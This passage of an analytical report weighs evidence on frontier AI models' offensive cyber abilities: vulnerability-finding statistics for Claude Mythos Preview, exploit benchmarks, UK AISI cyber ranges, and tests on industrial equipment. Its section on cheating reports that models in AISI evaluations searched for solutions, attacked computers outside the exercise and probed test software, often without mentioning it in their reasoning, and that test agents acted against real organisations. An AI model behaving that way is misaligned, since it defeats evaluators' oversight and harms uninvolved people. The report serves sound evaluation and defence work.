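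| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | About one candidate in six |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | Includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 after outside review, 3,225 directly from Anthropic |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainer has responded |
| Patched | 629 | The maintainer has released a fix, which users may not have installed |
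| Public identifiers | 733 | 230 CVE numbers and 503 GitHub advisories; one flaw can have both |

A CVE number is an entry in the international catalogue of known vulnerabilities. GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, issues its own advisories.

Nobody has examined most of the 37,966 candidates, so it would be a mistake to call them all vulnerabilities. The 94.2 percent confirmation rate covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, and Anthropic prioritises critical and high-severity ones. The rate measures how often the model was right that a bug existed, not how often it found something new and dangerous, because a reviewer can confirm a bug that someone else has already reported or that no attacker could normally reach.

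Anthropic warned in April that it might have to relax its rule that a person checks every report. By November, 63 percent of its reports had gone to maintainers without outside review, some because the maintainers had asked for that. Its totals for reports and acknowledgements fell between October and November, after it discovered that many reported findings were duplicates of one another.

The number of patches is low but has risen. Maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws (6 percent) by 22 May, according to dashboard text that Coopersmith (2026) copied to an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The share was 12 percent in November. Anthropic said in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

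VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. It counts 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September, and calls the project a staggering failure. Poireault (2026) repeated that figure in the trade press, in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The figure comes from Anthropic's ledger, a list of individual findings that is separate from the dashboard's totals. On the dashboard, the number of patches rose by 208 over roughly the same two months, from 421 to 629. Garrity had already complained in September that the two records did not match. Until Anthropic reconciles them, anyone citing a number of fixes should say which record it comes from.

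VulnCheck also argues that the ledger's duplicates (more than 1,600) and withdrawn findings (419) cast doubt on the confirmation rate. The duplicates mean that there are fewer separate flaws than findings, but they don't show that the model was wrong, because each may be a real bug. Withdrawals could cast more doubt on the rate, although Anthropic also withdraws entries to edit and refile them.

CVE numbers are no better as a measure of the total. VulnCheck attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic, almost twice as many as the dashboard lists, because it searches public records for any flaw credited to the company. One finding can also receive two numbers, and many real flaws never receive any because maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory.

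The number of separate new flaws is therefore between 629, the number maintainers have already patched, and 37,966, the number of candidates. Reviewers paid by Anthropic have confirmed thousands of findings as real, but the record does not yet show that maintainers agree thousands are new and serious.

A low number of patches is little reason to think attacks are unlikely. Maintainers may be slow to fix a flaw because they are busy, and an attacker who found the same flaw could use it in the meantime. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws with CVE numbers, which is evidence against an immediate wave of attacks through these flaws. It is weak evidence about what would happen if attackers had the model themselves, because they would keep their discoveries secret.

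### Flaws in software that infrastructure uses

Some of the published findings are in software related to essential services. The dashboard lists a high-severity memory error in open62541, an open-source library for the OPC UA standard, which industrial equipment uses to exchange data. It also lists a high-severity flaw in DHIS2, which many countries use to manage health data. Other findings are in wolfSSL and OpenSSL, which encrypt connections in many products. These entries are more useful for judging the claim about infrastructure than the total number of findings, because most findings have no obvious connection with power or water.

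Finding unknown vulnerabilities doesn't show that an attacker could stop a service, since a flaw in a library may be harmless in the product that contains it. Much of the software in industrial plants is also closed-source, meaning the manufacturer doesn't publish the code. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview can reconstruct plausible source code from the finished program, and that it found flaws in closed-source browsers, operating systems and phone firmware. When they wrote, none of these flaws had been fixed or made public, so the evidence for closed-source software was much weaker than for open-source.

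### Fifteen sealed documents

Anthropic could not publish unfixed flaws in April without helping attackers, so it published hashes, which are short codes computed from documents. Nobody can reconstruct a document from its hash, but anyone who later receives the document can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had the same document in April. Carlini and colleagues listed 15 hashes for reports and exploits covering web browsers, a smartphone lock screen, cryptography libraries and other software. They note that a hash shows only that a file existed, and that the file could have been empty.

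They promised to replace each hash with the document itself within 135 days of reporting the flaw. For a flaw reported on 7 April, the day of the post, the deadline was 20 August 2026. As of 17 July, they had not replaced any of the 15 hashes, but the deadlines had probably not passed.

The dashboard does not show whether Anthropic has released the 15 documents. Its ledger contains thousands of newer hashes, but Anthropic computed them with a different version of the hash function, so nobody can match them to the ones from April. In April, Anthropic described a memory error in an unnamed virtual machine monitor, software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart. The monitor was written in a language designed to prevent such errors. The dashboard now lists a similar flaw in Firecracker, which fits that description. The flaw appears likely to be the same one, but outsiders would need the original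 document to verify the match.

The newer system is easier to check. When the period of secrecy for a finding ends, Anthropic publishes the underlying document next to its hash, along with the project's name and the type of bug. A reader can then compare the severity ratings and confirm when Anthropic committed to the finding, which shows that the company did not invent it afterwards. The maintainers still have to judge whether the flaw matters.

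### What maintainers found

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has provided the strongest support from a maintainer. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla accepted these flaws as real, but the increase is harder to interpret because Mozilla may also have searched longer or in more places the second time.

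Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its team considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic's partners could not always speak freely about such results, but Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* describes how Anthropic relaxed limits on what they could share.

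The results were very different for curl, a data-transfer program that runs on a huge number of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a Mythos analysis of 178,000 lines of code and described it in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). The model reported five vulnerabilities. According to Garrity's summary, three were false alarms, one was a bug without security consequences, and one was real. *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*, published by the German technology site heise, noted that Stenberg had been complaining about worthless AI-generated bug reports at the start of the year.

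One real flaw in five reports is far below the 90 percent that Anthropic's reviewers confirmed, though five is a very small sample. The analysis described curl as one of the most heavily tested programs of its kind, so there may have been few flaws left to find. That could explain why the search found only one real flaw, but not why it produced three false alarms.

A larger sample followed in November. In October, Anthropic had launched OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source projects and sends its findings to maintainers who sign up. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that a colleague enrolled curl at the end of October and that the first reports arrived on 5 November. According to VulnCheck, curl had published 34 of the reports by 9 November. The maintainers had assessed 25 of these and decided that six, or 24 percent, were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They had yet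 to assess the other nine.

The gap between 24 and 94 percent comes partly from different criteria. Anthropic's reviewers check whether a bug exists, while curl's maintainers check whether it endangers users, so a real but harmless bug can pass the first review and fail the second. The maintainers' criterion matters much more to an attacker. Also, nobody had reviewed the scanner's reports before curl received them.

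### Whether other models could have found the same flaws

*Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, reports that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. If such models can find the same flaws, restricting Mythos Preview does little to stop attackers from finding them, and the increase in risk is smaller than the announcement suggested.

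Such a replication has an advantage over the original search because everyone already knows which code contains the flaw. Recognising a mistake in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it among millions of lines. A model that called every piece of code unsafe would also pass the test. A fair replication therefore has to include sound code, ideally the repaired version of the flawed code, and report how often the model raises a false alarm.

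Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (the small units that make up software), and ten of them contain a serious flaw. A small model that recognises 90 percent of the flawed functions and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others would raise about 509 alarms, of which nine would be real. Someone would have to check more than 50 alarms to find each real flaw.

Aisle's result is still relevant. For memory errors, AddressSanitizer can filter out false alarms automatically, as long as the model can write an input that triggers the flaw. A cheap model with such a check might carry out a real search by working through a program piece by piece. The only way to find out how well it does, and whether it costs less overall than a stronger model, is to give both models the same unsearched software and the same budget.

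Independent discoveries are better evidence that Anthropic's model is not unique. VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL flaw that Aisle found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic reported it. Garrity also counted 18 published findings that maintainers had already patched by the time Anthropic reported them. The model may still have found these flaws without help, but other people had found them too. Carlini and colleagues themselves say that the publicly available Opus 4.6 found high and critical flaws almost everywhere they looked. They saw a larger difference between the two models in exploiting flaws than in finding them.

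### What a credible claim should publish

Anyone who says that a model finds unknown vulnerabilities should publish enough for others to work out how many of them are new, serious and affordable to find. That requires:

- the model and scaffold, whether its safeguards were active, and how many hours people spent on the search
- the programs searched and the reasons for choosing them, including those in which the model found nothing
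- the number of runs and their total cost, with failed runs and human review counted
- the number of separate flaws left after removing duplicates and anything already reported or fixed
- the number of findings that outsiders checked, how they chose them, and what share were real, with memory errors and logic errors counted separately; the sample should include a random selection of findings at every severity level
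- the maintainers' severity ratings next to the model's
- the number of flaws that maintainers have acknowledged and patched, with dates, from a single set of records
- the results of an older or cheaper model on the same programs with the same budget
- the share of planted flaws that the model missed, since a search of live software cannot reveal it
- for a claim about infrastructure, the number of flaws in products that operators of essential services actually use, and whether an attacker could reach the faulty code in a normal installation

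## Measuring exploits and whole network intrusions

Researchers usually test the next two steps, exploiting a flaw and completing an intrusion, separately. In an exploit test, the model receives a known flaw and must take control of the program that contains it. In a cyber range, it usually starts inside the network and must reach a target several machines away.

### Exploits for Firefox

Anthropic's clearest evidence that Claude Mythos Preview differed from earlier models came from testing whether it could write exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, which runs code embedded in web pages, and Mozilla had fixed them in Firefox 148. Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced working exploits 181 times and gained partial control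 of the program another 29 times.

The 181 successes count successful attempts rather than separate flaws, and nobody can calculate a success rate without the exact number of attempts. The exploits also targeted a JavaScript shell, which runs Firefox's JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser. To attack a real user, someone would still have to escape the browser's sandbox, which keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. Carlini and colleagues describe one exploit that chained four browser flaws and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's, but a single success is little evidence of how often the model can do this.

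The value of an exploit depends on how much access the attacker already needs. Mythos Preview wrote one for FreeBSD, an operating system that many servers run, that let anyone who could reach the machine's file-sharing service take complete control without a password. The Linux exploits that Carlini and colleagues list in their overview gave extra rights to someone who could already run programs on the machine, so an intruder would first need another way in. The model also found a memory error in the virtual machine monitor mentioned earlier but could not build a working exploit for it, although crashing the host computer would have been easy.

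### Benchmarks of exploit writing

In April, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview. Two harder ones appeared within about a month. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on both.

ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 old flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome and many other programs. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix for the flaw. With V8's own sandbox left on, it tries to demonstrate 16 increasingly advanced abilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any instructions inside V8. Software scores each ability and repeats the tests of the more advanced ones with memory arranged differently, so an exploit that depends on one arrangement fails.

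Mythos Preview reached the top rung on 21 of the 41 flaws, counting the best of six trials on each. No other model reached it under the same conditions, though one did on two flaws when using a proprietary scaffold. Anthropic ran its own models and gave the transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified the results. In a browser, reaching the top rung means controlling one tab, and an attacker would need another exploit to take over the computer.

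*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger set of 898 old flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours. To succeed, it must run code with rights it should not have and use them to read a freshly generated secret text. A second AI model then reads the record and rejects the attempt if the exploit used a different flaw or copied a published exploit.

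| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) | Cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | Not published |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | $260 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | $420 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | $1,300 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | $680 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | $440 |
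| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | $1,400 |

The last column is the average cost of an attempt, multiplied by 898 and divided by the number of successes. Wang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.5's successful attempts cost about $23 each, but an attacker also has to pay for the failures, which brings the cost per success to $260. That is still trivial for the five-person team with $100,000 in the earlier example. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on the Linux kernel, so the ranking depends on the target.

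Mythos Preview's 157 exploits amount to 17 percent of the set, which understates its performance because some of the flaws can't give anyone control of the program. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites the benchmark's developers as saying that 60 to 70 percent of the flaws can. At the midpoint of that range, the model exploited about 27 percent of the exploitable flaws. Its attempts lasted an average of 102 minutes out of the 120 allowed, so many of them probably ran out of time.

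However, Wang and colleagues had switched off standard defences for these runs, including one that places a program at random positions in memory so that an attacker can't predict where anything is. Switching the defences on reduced success rates substantially but not to zero, so the 157 exploits are the wrong figure to cite as evidence about well-maintained systems.

The rule against using other flaws also lowers the count of successes. Mythos Preview read the secret text 226 times, 69 of them by some route other than the flaw it had been given. Excluding those 69 is right for a test of whether the model can exploit a particular flaw, but any of them would serve an attacker's purpose.

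Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them exploit tests, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, the UK government's cyber ranges and Anthropic's own test of stealing from smart contracts (programs that manage cryptocurrency), so the index doesn't independently confirm those results. Some people saw no difference between the two models, which Epoch AI attributes to several early comparisons that used an older version of Mythos Preview or benchmarks on which both models were already close to the maximum score.

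### How quickly a fix becomes an exploit

The fix for an N-day also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw and then write an exploit. This used to take specialists weeks. WannaCry, a worm that locked computers around the world in 2017, appeared 59 days after Microsoft released the fix. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much Anthropic's models shorten the time from fix to exploit.

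The test used 18 fixes for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Each model received the changed lines of code and the program before and after the change, without internet access. It had three attempts at each flaw, with up to three million tokens per attempt. A token is the unit in which models read and write text, often a word or part of one. Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 flaws and built working exploits for eight. Opus 4.8 triggered 11 and built working exploits for two.

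Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight within roughly 12 hours. Half of the fixes had been visible in Mozilla's public code for 19 days or more before users received them, so an attacker working at that speed would have had plenty of time. But the researchers ran the test months later, and for each flaw they counted only the fastest successful attempt. An attacker could match those times by running several attempts at once, but would have to pay for all of them.

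The second experiment used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel. Windows is closed-source, so the models had to work from the finished program and a rough reconstruction of the code. The flaws dated from January and February 2026, after the training data of every tested model ended. Mythos Preview used 18 of the flaws to crash the machine, for about $2,200. It used eight to gain full control, for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. No other model gained full control, though Opus 4.8 came close several times.

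Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and gained full control through one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. Companies that use such ratings to decide which fixes can wait may need to revise their priorities.

The results from Xiao and colleagues support a narrower claim than their conclusion that one person without specialised expertise can now turn a month of fixes into exploits in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars. The model exploited 44 percent of the Firefox flaws and 38 percent of the Windows flaws, and the Firefox exploits took half a day. Security researchers built the test machines, the tools and the software that checked the results, and no unskilled person took part. To exploit any of the Windows flaws, an attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine. Xiao and colleagues also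 note that an attacker still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

The speed matters for infrastructure because, as Xiao and colleagues point out, industrial control systems and medical devices may have fixed maintenance periods or built-in software that only the manufacturer can change. They didn't test any of this equipment, but many utilities and hospitals run Windows in their offices, where most intrusions begin.

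### A practice network: "The Last Ones"

An exploit test ends when the model controls one program. To measure what happens afterwards, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". The model has to complete 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking full control of it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, estimates that a human would need 20 hours.

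The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test the initial break-in. The model can use up to 100 million tokens. The network has no active defenders and lacks security tools that companies often install, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

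Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten runs. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. Most of that difference comes from the three complete runs. They account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 total steps, so its other seven runs averaged about 18, only slightly better than Opus 4.6.

A model must work very reliably to complete such a long chain even once. If every step had the same independent chance of success, a model that finished all 32 steps three times in ten would succeed at each step about 96 percent of the time (0.963³² ≈ 0.3). Real steps vary in difficulty, and a model can retry some of them, but the calculation shows why models that look equally good on short exercises perform differently on a range. AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks are an example of these short exercises,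 and Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 percent of the time.

In May, AISI tested a later checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed the range in six of ten runs, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The version of OpenAI's model is not entirely clear, because AISI's text calls it GPT-5.5 but the chart description in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* calls it "GPT-5.5-Cyber". Anyone comparing scores should check which version was tested, since two checkpoints of Mythos Preview had the same name.

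### What ten runs can show

Going from three completions to six looks like a doubling, but ten runs are too few to establish that. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. These are the exact (Clopper–Pearson) intervals for the range:

| Model | Complete runs | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31 percent |
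| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65 percent |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65 percent |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88 percent |

The intervals for the two Mythos Preview checkpoints overlap widely. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate, they would differ by at least three completions in about 37 percent of comparisons, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. Detecting a real rise from 30 to 60 percent with reasonable confidence would take about 42 runs of each checkpoint.

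The later checkpoint may well be better. It also completed AISI's other range, the industrial "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before, and AISI describes its cyber results as stronger overall. But the runs on "The Last Ones" don't prove by themselves that it is better. They are much better evidence that the later checkpoint outperforms Opus 4.6. If those two models were equally good, a gap as large as six completions to none would appear only about once in 90 comparisons.

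The lower end of the interval is often enough to assess danger. At a true success rate of 7 percent, an attacker who could try ten separate networks would still have about an even chance of taking over at least one (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). After ten failures, Opus 4.6's true success rate could still be as high as 31 percent, the upper end of its interval, so AISI's result doesn't show that older models are incapable of the attack.

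### Token budgets and the time-horizon trend

A model that runs out of tokens fails a task it might have finished with a larger budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have found no completions and might have concluded that the attack was beyond current models. Models also needed budgets above 10 million tokens to complete about 8 percent of AISI's shorter cyber tasks.

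Larger token budgets are affordable. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, tested models released up to November 2025. A run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each gain took about twice as many additional tokens as the last.

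Irregular suggests reporting the cost per success, which is how the last column of the ExploitGym table was calculated. With a very small budget, this cost is high because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to runs in which the model has already made a mistake it can't recover from. The lowest point is what an attacker who spends sensibly would pay per success.

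The effect of the budget also complicates AISI's best-known trend. AISI tracks a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80 percent reliability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both scored well above the new trend. METR, a non-profit research group, found a similar pace on software tasks, with a doubling time of 4.2 months by AISI's calculation.

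The trend comes from short, self-contained exercises, not from the ranges. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so they can't measure its limit. The trend also depends on a small number of models, though leaving out any one model before Mythos Preview kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

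To keep results comparable over time, AISI limited each of these attempts to 2.5 million tokens. When it raised the limit to 50 million, the horizon of the best models rose from about two hours to about 14. That is longer than any task in the set as AISI described it in May, so the figure is partly an extrapolation. The trend for models of the past year also became about 60 percent steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about three. Open-weight models were four to seven months behind in AISI's cyber tests, or about one to one and a half doublings at the 4.7-month rate.

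Even a long time horizon is far shorter than the months of preparation behind the Ukrainian blackouts. AISI estimates that a model needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a skilled human about an hour, and billions for a week's work. A billion tokens would cost about $1,200 at the price of the most expensive run in the study with Irregular, assuming that run used its full budget. Newer models may cost more, but the price of tokens alone is unlikely to stop a small group. However, 20-hour ranges don't test whether a model can keep making progress over weeks.

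### Scaffolds and runs that stop early

A weak scaffold lowers scores, much as a small budget does. Models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI gave its agents a tool that condenses the history of a long run. Without a similar tool, a model may lose track of passwords it has already collected. AISI deliberately used a simple scaffold to estimate time horizons and acknowledges that better scaffolds would produce higher results.

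Models also sometimes stop before the budget runs out. In ExploitGym, Opus 4.7 exploited seven flaws and spent an average of 14 minutes per attempt, while the older Opus 4.6 exploited 15 and spent an average of 67 minutes. Opus 4.7 was still capable, since Xiao and colleagues found that it could trigger 13 of the 21 Windows flaws. ExploitBench addresses early stopping by running every model a second time and prompting it to continue if it stops too soon. An attacker could do the same, so a test that ends when the model first stops may underestimate the risk.

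### Cheating

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as reaching the goal by an action that the task's rules forbid or that is outside the task's scope. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that weren't part of the exercise, or probed the testing software for the answer. AISI doesn't assume that the models intended to deceive anyone.

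All five models that AISI analysed tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from AISI's charts, ranging from 7.8 percent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475). These rates include failed attempts. AISI used another AI model to detect the attempts and warns that this detector probably missed some. Asking the models could not replace the detector, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

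AISI says its staff read the transcripts behind all its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model cheated successfully in them. But reviewers can only remove the cheating they recognise. If one of Mythos Preview's three completions in ten runs relied on an undetected shortcut, the correct count would be two. The risk is greater in tests with internet access, which AISI had allowed as standard. In one case, its test agents used that access to act against real people and organisations.

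Whether a shortcut invalidates a result depends on which ability the test is meant to measure. A model that downloads the solution to an exercise hasn't shown that it could break into an unfamiliar network. If it instead attacks the computer running the exercise, it has demonstrated a real offensive skill, but not the one being tested. Testers should therefore report such runs separately instead of counting them as successes or deleting them.

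### Networks with defenders

The absence of defenders probably inflates range scores more than cheating does. Suppose each of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones" had a 5 percent chance of alerting staff who then removed the intruder. An intruder who made no other mistakes would finish only 19 percent of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). The later Mythos Preview checkpoint, which completed six of ten undefended runs, would complete about 12 percent of defended runs. With a 1 percent chance per step, it would complete about 43 percent. A model might also take more care to avoid detection if the test penalised detectable activity, so nobody can calculate its performance on a defended network from the existing scores.

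Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* comes closer to such a test. Its private scenarios are based on real incidents, with monitoring tools that respond to the attacker and simulated employees who may fall for a deceptive message. Several routes can lead to the goal, and the model has to recover from its own errors. Only complete runs count. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed 29.2 percent of its runs, Opus 4.8 completed 16.6 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro completed none. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, completed 36.7 percent.

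These are the best available indications that models can finish an intrusion when something in the network reacts to them, but they are not results against a professional security team. Irregular doesn't publish the scenarios, which keeps the solutions out of training data but also prevents outsiders from judging how hard the monitoring is to evade. Mythos Preview's 29 percent is almost the same as its three in ten on "The Last Ones", but the tasks differ too much for this to show that defences had no effect.

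*AgentCyberRange* (2026) is an open benchmark that combines breaking in through a web application with what an intruder does after gaining a foothold. It covers the break-in, which "The Last Ones" leaves out. Its software sets up the networks and checks results automatically, so independent researchers can repeat a company's test. However, future models may train on the solutions to any open range, so early scores are more trustworthy than later ones.

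In April, AISI announced plans for ranges with active monitoring and live incident response, because undefended ranges would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models. No post title on AISI's blog up to late October mentions results from such a range, or a range score for a model released since August. AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra in September, but it measured how often the model carried out unrequested attacks in simulations, not whether it could get past defenders.

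## Tests against industrial control systems

An intruder who controls every office computer at a water company may still not know how to stop the water. The company's operational technology (OT), which runs the pumps and valves, differs from office IT in ways that "The Last Ones" and similar ranges don't reproduce. In 2026, AISI and several security companies tested models on industrial equipment, or on simulations or descriptions of it.

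### How OT differs from office IT

Offices run much the same software, so a method that works on one Windows network often works on the next. Industrial sites vary much more. In *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, Cary and Cebul (2020) say these sites are hard to attack because of their distinct structures, their mix of operational technology (OT) and IT, and their proprietary protocols, the message formats devices use to exchange readings and commands. Two water treatment plants with the same owner may have controllers from different manufacturers, installed decades apart. A model has probably read much less about such equipment than about Windows.

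Small, rugged computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs) handle most of the control at a site, reading sensors and operating pumps, valves and motors. Staff supervise them through SCADA software. Safety controllers like those Triton targeted, and mechanical devices such as relief valves, can halt a dangerous process whatever the PLC commands. If an intruder stops a pump, an alarm may sound, someone may restart the pump by hand, and a full storage tank may keep the taps running in the meantime.

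An attacker who wants a lasting effect therefore has to understand the process. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an intruder at an Israeli food producer who changed valve settings in a refrigeration system, which flooded the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide and destroyed them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The commands were easy to send, but the intruder had to know where the liquid would go and that the compressors would not survive it. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, got much less far. Its function meant to raise chlorine levels and pressure was never finished.

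Industrial equipment can also fail when nobody intends it to. Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* points out that unexpected traffic or an unusual command may upset a delicate process. Even a clumsy attack can therefore stop a plant, which helps attackers who would accept any disruption. But attackers who want a particular effect may accidentally break the device they need to cause it.

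### Controllers that obey anyone

Many PLCs carry out any correctly formatted command without checking who sent it, and others still have the manufacturer's default password. An attacker who can reach such a controller needs no zero-day. Help Net Security reports that a group US agencies believe is affiliated with Iran has used the manufacturer's own configuration software to attack exposed controllers since at least March 2026. Forescout, a network security company, notes that several well-known OT attacks also relied on legitimate engineering protocols.

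A model's record of finding zero-days is a poor guide to the danger it poses to operational technology. An attacker doesn't need a new flaw to get into a site that uses default passwords, so a model that has never found one could still help. Even a model that has found hundreds might be unable to identify which valve is critical to the physical process.

Help Net Security argues that models are beginning to supply the missing knowledge. Its example is an intrusion at a Mexican water utility, where Claude recognised the importance of an industrial gateway that the attacker hadn't been looking for. But recognising an important device takes far less engineering than working out how to damage what it controls.

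### From the office network to moving equipment

AISI's second cyber range, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The newest were the first to complete any steps reliably, but they averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven, and no run got past three. Claude Mythos Preview also failed to finish the range when AISI tested it in April. It got stuck on the IT sections, so AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking operational technology.

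The later checkpoint that AISI tested in May completed "Cooling Tower" in three of ten runs, which required completing the industrial steps. It completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten, even though that range has 32 steps and "Cooling Tower" has seven. If every step in a range had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 84 percent in "Cooling Tower" (0.842⁷ ≈ 0.3) and 98 percent in "The Last Ones" (0.984³² ≈ 0.6). The industrial steps may be harder, or AISI may have divided the attack into larger steps. With only ten runs on each range, the true completion rates are very uncertain.

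Like the office range, "Cooling Tower" starts after the break-in and has no active defenders. It also runs on simulated equipment.

Booz Allen, a consulting company that works largely for the US government, tested two frontier models on real equipment. In a study published on 6 October 2026, it had them attack an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, built to resemble a factory. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes hundreds of IT and OT devices in layered zones, including real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The operators gave the models the network boundaries and general directions, but no source code, engineering documents or guidance on OT.

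The models met all eight objectives. In one run, they got from the perimeter to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, they found the robotic arm, gained administrative control of it and moved it within minutes. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes the 16-minute run as starting from a perimeter compromise, so the time may not include the initial break-in. The press accounts give no other exact time, no average and no number of attempts at each objective, so this may well be the fastest run.

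How the models responded to setbacks is more informative than how long they took. One model changed the wrong version of an operator display and detected that the screens had not changed. It then identified the version the control room was using and changed that one. It also found that one SCADA gateway had open, authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every PLC the model had identified. An attacker who controlled that gateway could operate the equipment while showing operators false readings, as Stuxnet did.

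The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, so the study is better evidence that models can exploit weak OT security than that they can find new flaws in industrial equipment. An earlier Booz Allen report had shown a clear limit on models' ability to find new flaws. All nine frontier models tested on a real, unseen flaw in a large software library scored zero, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*.

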